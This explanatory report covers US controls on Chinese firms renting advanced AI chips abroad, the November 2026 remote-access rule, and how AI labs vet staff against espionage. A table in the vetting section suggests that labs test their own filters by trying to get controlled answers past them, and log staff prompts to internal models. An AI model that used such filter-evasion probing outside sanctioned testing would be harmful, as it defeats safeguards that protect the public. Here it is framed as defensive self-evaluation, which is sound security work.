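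Even a small rental can be enough to train a "student" model on answers collected from another model, a technique called distillation. If each of the 800,000 or so examples behind DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models is 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) long and the student has 32 billion weights, one pass through the examples takes about 8 × 10^20 operations (FLOP), at roughly six per weight per token. Eight H100s could do that in three days. Creating the original student model takes thousands of times more computation, but a developer can download an open one. Limits on large rentals would therefore do little to prevent this kind of distillation.

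### Chinese companies that rented restricted chips

In October 2023, a year after it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, the United States extended the licence requirement to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), that wording did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing power to a Chinese customer. Chinese companies therefore appeared able to rent the best chips, which they could not lawfully buy.

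The clearest numbers are for a rental by INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the company gained the use of about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia in a deal worth up to $100 million. The operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, so the arrangement looked much like a purchase by proxy. These were Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, which are more than twice as fast per chip as the H100. At 40 percent utilisation, they could do about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and would need roughly a year and a half to reach 10^26.

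Telepolis also reports allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their Qwen and Doubao models on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ByteDance has also rented from American companies. News emerged in 2024 that Oracle was supplying it with advanced Nvidia chips, according to ServerNews' *Безоблачно*. The article adds that Chinese companies had used Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds to reach restricted chips since at least 2023.

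The total is much less certain. Dylan Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. He attributed a lot of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. This is one analyst's estimate, and it measures data-centre capacity, not the number of advanced chips.

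Some companies may have combined renting with smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American investigators suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal inquiry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

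Sales figures can't distinguish between the two practices, because a billing address doesn't show where a chip ended up or who used it. JPMorgan found that the share of Nvidia's revenue from customers with Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 percent in the years after the controls began, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

### Attempts to regulate rentals before November 2026

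In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The executive order behind the reporting requirement set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

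A French bank would have had to identify itself under this plan, just as a Chinese lab would. But the plan did not cover foreign data centre operators that sold their own service, such as an Indonesian company with its own chips.

In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* that supplying chips to a data centre might require a licence if the centre would train models for companies headquartered in China or other listed countries. Changing the use of chips already there, or any help from Americans, might also require one. The statement mentions foreign cloud providers specifically, whereas earlier rules and guidance had referred only to American ones, according to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*.

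Under the warning, a licence requirement could arise only if the supplier knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so training an ordinary commercial chatbot seemed to be allowed. The statement set no minimum number of chips or days. Under companion guidance, exporters were to look closely at data centres that could run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips, according to Mayer Brown (2025). If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts would power roughly 7,000 chips.

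Congress tried to give BIS clearer powers. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS license remote access to controlled items and punish violations, as it does for exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators back a Senate version. The bill had not cleared the Senate by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, although ServerNews described the House vote as if it had already banned Chinese companies from renting the chips. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

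The administration allowed some sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to approved customers in China. A January 2026 rule permitted these sales only if the recipient screened its own customers, to stop unauthorised parties from logging in to the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

In May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's offices in any other country. But its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that the reminder didn't require them to stop using chips they already had.

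### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS then issued a new rule on remote access without waiting for the Senate, and the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said it was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

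Under the main provision, a supplier of advanced chips, or of servers that contain them, needs a licence if it knows that the hardware is going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

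The threshold is measured in *total processing performance* (TPP), a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or five racks of GB200s exceed the threshold. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia would have a combined TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold.

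Customers can't avoid the threshold by splitting a rental between sites that share work as a unified whole, or by renting through a middleman. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies from the listed countries. It would therefore cover a Singaporean start-up that trained a model for ByteDance, even if the start-up had no Chinese owner.

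The requirement can also arise after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia buys its chips for local banks and later rents them to Alibaba, it must get a licence before it crosses the threshold, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will judge each application individually, so approval is possible.

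Suppliers to a data centre have to find out who its customers are. They need records of the centre's own checks on those customers, including whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any of them. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

The rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for a *commercial recommender system*, which is software used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products or content. To qualify, the exporter must report the arrangement. Under this exemption, ByteDance could rent chips to choose which videos to show TikTok users, but not to generate new videos. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers recommenders a smaller threat. But the same chips can do either job, so someone has to check what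 the customer is running.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil in any quantity, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Exports to about 40 other countries already required one, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American companies are exempt in the five countries if they or their suppliers meet monthly reporting requirements, but they are not exempt from the data-centre provision. Oracle could ship chips to its own site in Malaysia without a country licence, but it would still need a licence under that provision to rent a thousand H100s there to ByteDance.

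BIS also claims that an older rule already restricted some rentals. It reads the 2023 wording "for an entity" as covering chips in any foreign data centre where a company from a listed country uses more than half of the computing power. Under this reading, a small centre with 100 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, would break the rule despite being far below the new threshold. BIS says companies that have broken the rule should report themselves.

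That claim will surprise many operators, and BIS's own conduct is evidence against it. The claim conflicts with the 2009 opinion, and BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the power the act would give it. Without waiting for a court to decide, Nvidia has told customers that it will not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed by ABP Live.

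WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule. BIS has a stronger case for restricting how buyers use American chips, since export controls have long covered how hardware is used after a sale. Requiring a Malaysian operator to get a licence to continue an existing service is harder to justify, and WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift.

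### Headquarters, quantity and duration

The table compares what triggers each rule. It omits the Remote Access Security Act because the bill would leave such details largely to BIS.

| Rule | Customer's nationality | Headquarters | Quantity | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal, never in force | Yes, any foreign customer | No | Only for reports on training | No |
| 2023 chip rule, as BIS now reads it | No | Yes | More than half of a data centre's computing power | No |
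| May 2025 policy statement | No | Yes | No | No |
| November 2026 rule | No | Yes | More than 12 million TPP | No |

The new rule depends on where a company is headquartered, while the deemed-export rule depends on a person's nationality. A Chinese citizen who runs a company in London can rent 5,000 H100s in Norway without triggering the new rule, as long as the company has no parent in a listed country and isn't working for a customer from one. An American engineer who books the same chips for ByteDance's office in California does trigger it. Using headquarters makes sense for a rental because the company gets the finished model, while the engineer who started the job may never see it again.

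The November rule limits how much computing power a company can use at once, but not for how long. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one who rents 10,000 for a day exceeds it, even though the first gets about 25 times as much computing. A limit on *chip-hours*, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use, would treat these two customers more consistently.

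Using capacity instead is practical because a supplier can ask a data centre how many chips it plans to rent to Chinese companies, but neither knows at the time of sale how long the customers will stay. Capacity also matters more for frontier training, where speed is important. A customer renting capacity at the threshold and using 16-bit operations at 40 percent utilisation would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, by which time the model would be worthless. Using 8-bit arithmetic, as many developers now do, would double the speed, but reaching that total would still take about five years.

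The threshold is therefore very low for a rule about the largest models. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. A low threshold does provide a safety margin against evasion, since even ten unconnected sites just below it would together need about a year to do 10^26 operations. But if a company connected the sites to train one model, they would count as linked data centres and their combined total would require a licence. The company could still use the sites separately to train smaller models or to run finished ones for its customers.

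### Whether restricting rentals is worth the cost

Supporters of restricting rentals argue that a ban on chip sales achieves little if the same company can rent the chips in another country. Michael Lawler, the Republican congressman who introduced the House bill, told Congress that "physical export controls" don't apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power matters much more at the frontier than secret methods do, so restricting it could slow a rival more than tighter secrecy would. BIS argues that models built with rented computing power could support espionage, cyberattacks and weapons development.

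Renting has one security advantage over selling, because a data centre's operator can monitor how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access, which a seller can't do once a chip is in Shanghai. If Chinese companies respond to the new rule by smuggling more chips, the United States will have less oversight than before. But the advantage of renting only matters if the operator knows who its customers are and is willing to lose them. An Indonesian operator that has bought 2,300 chips for a single customer has little reason to cut that customer off.

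Customers can also switch suppliers. Telepolis describes chips from Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon as slower than Western chips and says they use more power, so losing access to Nvidia's chips would hurt Chinese labs now. It would also give Huawei more customers and more money to improve its chips. The main uncertainty in the case for control is how quickly Huawei could improve them, because a rule that delays Chinese labs by two years may be worthwhile even if it eventually helps Huawei compete with Nvidia.

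Nvidia, American cloud companies and data centres in countries such as Malaysia would lose revenue under a ban on remote access, and ServerNews suggests that some Asian companies could go out of business. The total loss is hard to estimate, partly because Nvidia stopped publishing its Singapore sales figure in July 2025. According to Crowell & Moring, cloud companies have spent nearly twenty years building compliance systems on the assumption that selling computing power isn't an export, and would have to rebuild them even if they had no Chinese customers.

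Weak customer checks are probably the most serious problem. The supplier relies on what the data centre reports, and the data centre relies on what its customers say about their owners. A Chinese company could rent through a shell company or a chain of resellers. The presumption of knowledge gives suppliers a reason to ask more questions, but it works best against customers who refuse to answer, and a customer with convincing false papers may pass.

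Large rentals are harder to disguise than the distillation campaigns were, though. A lab can mistake a fake account for an ordinary customer, but a data centre operator would notice a customer that needs a thousand connected chips for three months. Such a contract requires negotiation, a large payment and usually engineers on both sides. Investigators can look for a few dozen contracts of this size, whereas an eight-chip rental, which is enough for a small distillation run, looks like thousands of ordinary jobs.

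Moving the work to Europe wouldn't avoid the rule, because it covers foreign data centres everywhere. According to NDTV Profit, the US government has accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and the company reportedly sought access through European ones too. Moving the work to the United States might avoid it. The National Law Review points out that the November rule doesn't apply to chips installed in an American data centre, because they have never left the country. ByteDance could therefore need a licensed supplier to rent a thousand H100s in Malaysia, but no licence under this rule to rent them in Virginia.

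American officials could investigate a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia. But the 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers never took effect. Under the May 2025 statement, an American provider may still need a licence if it knowingly helps to train a model for weapons or military intelligence. If the customer says it is training a shopping assistant, the provider has little reason to think it needs a licence.

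## Vetting and graded access inside the labs

A lab can't take back what an engineer has already read, but it can decide in advance which files each person may open and vet people more closely for access to more valuable files. Companies that handle export-controlled technology have long done this under a *technology control plan*, which sets out in writing who may access the technology and under what safeguards.

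A company may need such a plan when it applies for a deemed-export licence. Few labs have had to apply, because ordinary training methods are not on the control list. Khawam and Schnabel argue in Just Security that every frontier lab should have a plan anyway if its foreign staff might come across controlled information.

### The parts of a technology control plan

BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* list six parts. The examples in the table are illustrations, not official requirements.

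| Part | At a chip maker | What an AI lab might add |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | An executive who answers for export compliance | Authority to delay a test or a launch |
| Physical security | Badges and locked areas | Separate rooms for showing unreleased models |
| Information security | Controlled files on a restricted server | Logs of what staff ask internal models and what the models answer |
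| Personnel screening | Checks on immigration status and foreign ties | Deeper checks on people who test for dangerous abilities |
| Training | Lessons on which drawings staff may share | Practice in recognising a controlled answer and stopping |
| Self-evaluation | A yearly comparison of access records with licences | Attempts to get controlled answers past the lab's own filters |

The other five parts all slow people down, so they depend on management commitment. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security.

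Information security changes most when a model is involved. A model can write controlled information itself, so records of who opened which file are not enough. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want labs to log prompts and answers too, and they expect the logs to deter misuse.

Reading the logs is harder than keeping them, so a lab should probably log everything and have people read mainly the exchanges from dangerous tests. To take invented numbers, suppose that staff have 100,000 exchanges a day with internal models, that one of them contains controlled information, and that an automatic filter wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers then get about 1,000 false alarms a day for one real case. If a team testing for weapons knowledge has 500 exchanges a day, 50 of them controlled, the same filter gives its reviewers four or five false alarms a day.

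The log is itself a risk because it holds the most dangerous answers in one place, so a lab would have to guard it at least as strictly as the tests. Logging also can't undo a release, because the employee has already read the answer by the time anyone reviews it.

BIS's standard licence conditions treat long and short stays differently. Under its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the employer reports once a year on any change in the person's immigration or employment status, including a departure and, if known, the reason for it. This condition may not apply to a plant tour or a visit of less than a year. BIS adds that employers often report "no change" when the visa on file has expired, which is the kind of mistake self-evaluation is supposed to catch.

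### Three depths of vetting

Khawam and Schnabel base their three levels of vetting on the harm a person's access could do. For most employees, a lab would only check their immigration status and search for their names on government lists of restricted people and organisations.

People who query unreleased models or test for dangerous abilities would also go through a review of their foreign contacts. This review could follow the arms-export rules, which take into account regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a person might pass technology on.

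The few people who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous review, including a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. Labs could borrow the government's guidelines for security clearances, whose criteria include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability.

The review of contacts is the hardest of the three to do fairly. A Chinese engineer who calls her parents every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and so do most of her Chinese colleagues. Unless the reviewer distinguishes family from officials and business partners, the review in effect screens people by nationality.

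Vetting also depends on what people disclose. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer whose organisation helps companies counter economic espionage, told senators that a company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme tied to the Chinese military. He said American law does not require the employee or the programme to disclose it (Lyons, 2026, *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*).

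A plan that covered only foreign persons would have missed Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan, because both had green cards. If a lab grades people by what they can access, it has to include permanent residents and citizens.

### Security levels for labs and for jobs

The most detailed proposal for grading a lab's whole workforce comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together security staff from AI labs, data-centre companies and government. "SL5" means Security Level 5, the top of a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The scale rates an organisation by the strongest attacker it could probably keep from stealing its model weights.

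| RAND level | Attackers the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and many insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

For the last row, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical operation equal to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The paper, a preliminary draft from March 2026, also introduces a second five-step scale, called sensitivity levels, to rate jobs. A lab at SL5 would still have many employees at sensitivity level 1.

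| Sensitivity level | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| 3 | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also giving notice of travel, and two-person approval for critical operations |
| 5 | Also special rules for custodians of the weights, and restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and at levels 4 and 5 the lab also interviews the employee and their references. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1, and the interval shortens at higher levels to 13 months at level 5. It also immediately rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job.

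The draft combines vetting with technical controls. The weights would sit in isolated enclaves, on a network with no outside connection, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would slow any copying. Engineers couldn't write code interactively inside an enclave, because the lab would first have to test and sign it elsewhere. These controls would also stop someone who had passed every interview, but they would make it much harder to debug a training run.

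Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company can find out little about the people it vets, and they doubt that vetting without government help would be enough against a determined state. The draft's *Open Questions* include how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, which is a large omission for an industry that recruits worldwide.

Labs rarely say which of RAND's security levels they have reached. The draft's target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5, and that labs seem likely to automate AI research before they reach it. OpenAI's security chiefs and Anthropic's deputy chief are listed as contributors to the draft, though it cautions that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

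Anthropic has been unusually specific about the limits of its security. When it adopted stronger security for its models in May 2025, it said the standard was not meant to stop state-backed attackers, or sophisticated insiders who already had access to systems that process the weights. Graded vetting is meant to deal with these people.

### What the labs do now

Google and OpenAI had stepped up staff screening by June 2024, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Empresas do Vale do Silício reforçam segurança após casos de espionagem chinesa* (2024). The article also reported concern about growing xenophobia at technology companies.

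OpenAI then began "information tenting", limiting who may see sensitive projects and where staff may discuss them. Citing a Financial Times report, Wilkins writes in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that by July 2025 the company had fingerprint scanners on its premises and that its computers blocked outside connections unless someone approved them. The separate meeting areas at its offices serve the same purpose.

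OpenAI seems to have introduced this separation later in its computer systems. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder used to offer some protection, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. NDTV quotes OpenAI as saying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains no model weights. According to one of Reuters' sources, the executive in charge of a new security drive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to it in August 2026.

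OpenAI also trains its staff to expect spies. In one scenario, a stranger with a child at a San Francisco playground asks an employee friendly questions about work. Staff learn to wipe whiteboards, leave clothes with the company's logo at home and be wary of sudden romantic interest, according to *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal story in Mint. The story reports that Anthropic and Google give similar warnings. This training covers leaks through conversation, which access controls can't stop.

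Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence agencies to look for threats among its employees. Constantin reports that the company told the Financial Times it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. OpenAI told the newspaper that it treats protecting its technology, data and people as "a matter of national importance". In these statements, neither company said how many people can reach the weights or how often it reviews their permissions. Meta's closed building is a clearer example of graded access.

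In April 2026 two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, asked nine AI companies how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage, according to *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Detailed answers would be more informative than the press statements, but a lab has good reason not to publish the details of its defences.

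Limiting what each employee can open also limits what a hacker can reach with that employee's stolen login, so graded access would be worth having even if every employee were honest. In July the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached internal systems, including the shared code store. In October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had got into Anthropic's Slack channels, where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records.

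### The government's offer of help

A company can't search intelligence files, but the government could help it vet staff under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence and joint security exercises. The agencies' 120-day deadline passed in early October 2026.

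There is little public sign that labs have since received help with vetting. David Feith, a Hudson Institute fellow, still urged Washington to provide "investigative and vetting support" in testimony to the House Intelligence Committee after a power-grid disturbance on 22 July (Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*). But his testimony came before the deadline, and the memorandum doesn't require agencies to announce partnerships, so some labs may be getting help quietly.

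Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and tell the lab only whether it recommends giving someone access. This would protect sources, and the lab would not have to hold intelligence about its own staff. But it would make mistakes hard to correct. If an agency confused an engineer with someone of the same name, neither she nor her manager would know what to dispute.

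### What employment law allows

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Lyons told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company would not want to show a candidate its counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel propose that Congress override these requirements only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

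The objection has some force in the case of a real spy, who would learn what the investigators had noticed. For everyone else the right to a copy is useful, because background reports contain errors and the applicant is often best placed to spot them. The law also doesn't stop a lab from asking candidates about their foreign ties itself, or from monitoring how staff use its systems, although *Open Questions* lists the feasibility of monitoring in California and Illinois as unresolved.

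Federal law restricts how labs can use citizenship and national origin in vetting. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from refusing to hire US citizens, refugees, asylees or recent permanent residents because of their citizenship status. People on H-1B visas don't have this protection, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects them, like everyone else, from discrimination by national origin in hiring and working conditions. A lab that put only its Chinese-American staff through extra interviews would therefore take a serious legal risk.

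Both statutes make exceptions for requirements that the government imposes, but employers have sometimes assumed that export law requires more than it does. BIS says the EAR do not prohibit or regulate hiring foreign nationals. They restrict what an employer may show a foreign person once that person is at work.

The Justice Department sued SpaceX over this in August 2023. It alleged that from 2018 to 2022 the company discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and refused to hire them, wrongly claiming that export law allowed it to employ only citizens and green-card holders. Export law treats refugees and asylees like permanent residents. A federal judge in Texas halted the proceedings in November 2023 over the constitutional status of the department's administrative judges. The department moved to drop the case in February 2025, and no court decided whether SpaceX had discriminated.

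General Motors settled a smaller case in April 2023 for $365,000. It had combined its export-control check with its check of new employees' right to work, and had required permanent residents to produce an unexpired foreign passport, which neither check called for. A lab can avoid this mistake by first asking only whether a person is a foreign person in the legal sense, then asking for a nationality only if the answer is yes and the job involves controlled technology.

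These laws give labs a practical reason to set vetting requirements by the assets a person can access. If everyone who can move the model weights must report foreign travel, the rule covers an engineer from Ohio as well as one from Shanghai, which makes it much easier to defend than a rule for the engineer from Shanghai alone. How far a lab should consider nationality when it reviews the reports is a separate dispute.

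### Rights, tenure and visitors

A rough calculation shows how much a lab can gain by limiting who can copy its model weights. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights given the chance, and that the lab has 3,000 employees. If all of them can copy the weights, the chance that at least one is a thief is about 95 percent. If only 50 can, it falls to 4.9 percent. If copying also requires two of those 50 to act together, a theft needs at least two thieves among them, and the chance of that is about 0.12 percent.

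The numbers are invented, and the last one is too optimistic, because a state that has recruited one custodian will try to recruit another, and a thief may trick an honest colleague into approving a transfer. Still, no limit on length of stay could achieve nearly as much, because a new custodian needs only minutes or hours to copy the files.

Length of stay is more useful for timing checks. The draft SL5 standard's intervals can be tested on the case of Ding, whom Google hired in May 2019. Screening every 18 months would have meant a check in May 2022, the month he began uploading files, when there may have been little to find. Screening every 13 months would have meant a check in August 2022. He had been discussing a job with a Chinese company two months earlier, and most of a year's copying was still ahead. Either check would have caught him only if the reviewer had looked at his uploads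 or he had told the truth about the job.

Old permissions also build up over time. An engineer who changes teams twice may still be able to open the first team's files unless someone removes the access. If a lab grades access by job but never withdraws old permissions, access will slowly go back to depending on how long someone has worked there.

Grading access by rights works least well for know-how, which researchers pick up by doing their jobs. It also covers little of what people say in conversation. The recorder at OpenAI was in a conference room, where the most sensitive information was what executives said, and a scheme built around weight files could easily rate such a room too low.

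Few labs would spend weeks interviewing a guest who stays an afternoon, so the controls on visitors depend on which room they enter. Under the draft SL5 standard, anyone without the highest clearance needs a continuous escort in the protected areas, and the lab logs what they do there. This applies both to a repair technician on a one-hour call and to an employee of ten years with level 4 clearance. For a demonstration, the host can type the prompts or let the guest use only the public version of the model.

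An escort is much less useful once a guest needs a login, because nobody can watch every file the guest opens. The lab should then vet the guest for everything the account can access, even if the visit lasts only two days.

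## Whether nationality predicts risk, and what exclusion costs

A lab that vets everyone who can copy its weights still has to decide how much Chinese nationality should count against an applicant. The case for counting it heavily depends only on the Chinese government being able to pressure its citizens in ways an American employer can't see or prevent, so it can hold even if most Chinese researchers are honest.

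### Pressure from home

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Under Article 7, Chinese organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, with no exception for citizens abroad. How much this compels in practice is disputed, since another article requires intelligence work to respect people's rights. The law probably matters less than the state's power over people's families, because officials can pressure an engineer in San Francisco by visiting her parents in Wuhan, with or without Article 7.

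The Chinese state has used relatives this way. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official in New Jersey return to China. Participants had flown in his elderly father to tell him to go back. Beijing wanted to prosecute the man, however, not to obtain technology, and the known cases at AI labs don't involve threats to anyone's family.

Coercion is also the hardest risk for vetting to catch, because a background check covers what someone has already done. If officials first approach an engineer three years after she joins, she had nothing to hide when she interviewed.

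But nationality is a poor guide to who is exposed to this kind of pressure, and where people's families live is a better one. A Chinese citizen with a green card is still subject to Chinese law, yet the deemed-export rule treats her like an American. If she naturalises, China no longer counts her as a citizen, but her parents still live there. An American who marries someone from Shanghai gains relatives there too, while a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to Toronto is much harder to pressure.

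### Jacob Coxon's 90 percent

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was 90 percent sure China had spies at both companies. He had resigned from Anthropic the month before over the risks of AI.

He presented the figure as his own estimate. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro” de que* (2026), he said people inside the companies talk about spies, sometimes as a joke, but that the matter is serious. He accused nobody by name, said he didn't want a witch hunt, and admitted he was no expert in security procedures. UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, notes that he offered no evidence. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible on social media, according to Antena 3's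 *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*.

Triolo has a point, because the claim casts suspicion on colleagues who can't disprove it. But the claim isn't far-fetched. Anthropic has told investors that it expects people to apply under false identities, and Coxon may simply think that China would be foolish not to try.

Even if Coxon is right, his estimate implies very little about any particular colleague. Suppose a lab has 1,000 Chinese employees (an invented number), each with the same small, independent chance of being a spy. If that chance is only about 0.23 percent, or one in 435, the chance of at least one spy is 90 percent. Someone can therefore accept Coxon's figure and still be more than 99 percent sure that a particular Chinese colleague is not a spy.

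Coxon wants stricter checks on staff and complained that the labs don't do background checks, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that it vets staff strictly. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he also favours hiring rules like those for defence contractors. He expects an eventual ban on Chinese citizens and told the podcast that the prospect made him a little sad, because they are his friends.

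### Ten spies among 10,000 staff

When spies are rare, a security check can flag far more honest people than spies. In an example with hypothetical numbers, a group of labs has 10,000 staff, ten of whom are spies, and a check catches half the spies but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest staff. It flags five spies and about 500 honest staff, so a flagged person has only about a 1 percent chance of being a spy.

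Whether that is acceptable depends on what the lab does with the 505 people flagged. If it only looks at their download logs, the innocent ones may never notice. If it suspends them, it loses 5 percent of its workforce and still employs the five spies the check missed. A second, independent check of the same quality on everyone flagged would leave about 25 innocent people under suspicion, but only two or three of the ten spies.

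If 2,000 of the staff are citizens of a rival country and seven of the ten spies are among them, each of those citizens is about nine times as likely to be a spy as anyone else on the staff.

| Measure | Spies caught or removed | Innocent people affected | Innocent people per spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on all staff | 5 | About 500 flagged | 100 |
| Same check, on the rival's citizens only | 3 or 4 | About 100 flagged | 28 |
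| Ban on the rival's citizens | 7 | 1,993 excluded | 285 |

A ban removes the most spies here, but it excludes far more innocent people per spy than either check flags, and three spies remain. The middle row is the best statistical argument for taking nationality into account. If the rival's citizens are nine times as risky, checking them first finds more spies for each false alarm. Nobody outside the labs knows the real ratio, and nationality becomes less useful as that ratio approaches one.

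The rival can also change the ratio by recruiting people the ban doesn't cover. China's intelligence services already recruit Americans. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer with heavy debts, sold them secrets after a contact first approached him on LinkedIn, and he received a 20-year prison sentence in 2019. If a ban led the rival to replace four of its seven spies with people like Mallory, the lab would exclude almost 2,000 people to keep out three spies.

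Other countries spy too, and some people steal secrets without working for any government. Klaus Fuchs was a British citizen when he passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, Peter Williams is Australian, and xAI accuses Xuechen Li of taking its files to an American competitor.

### What the China Initiative did to scientists

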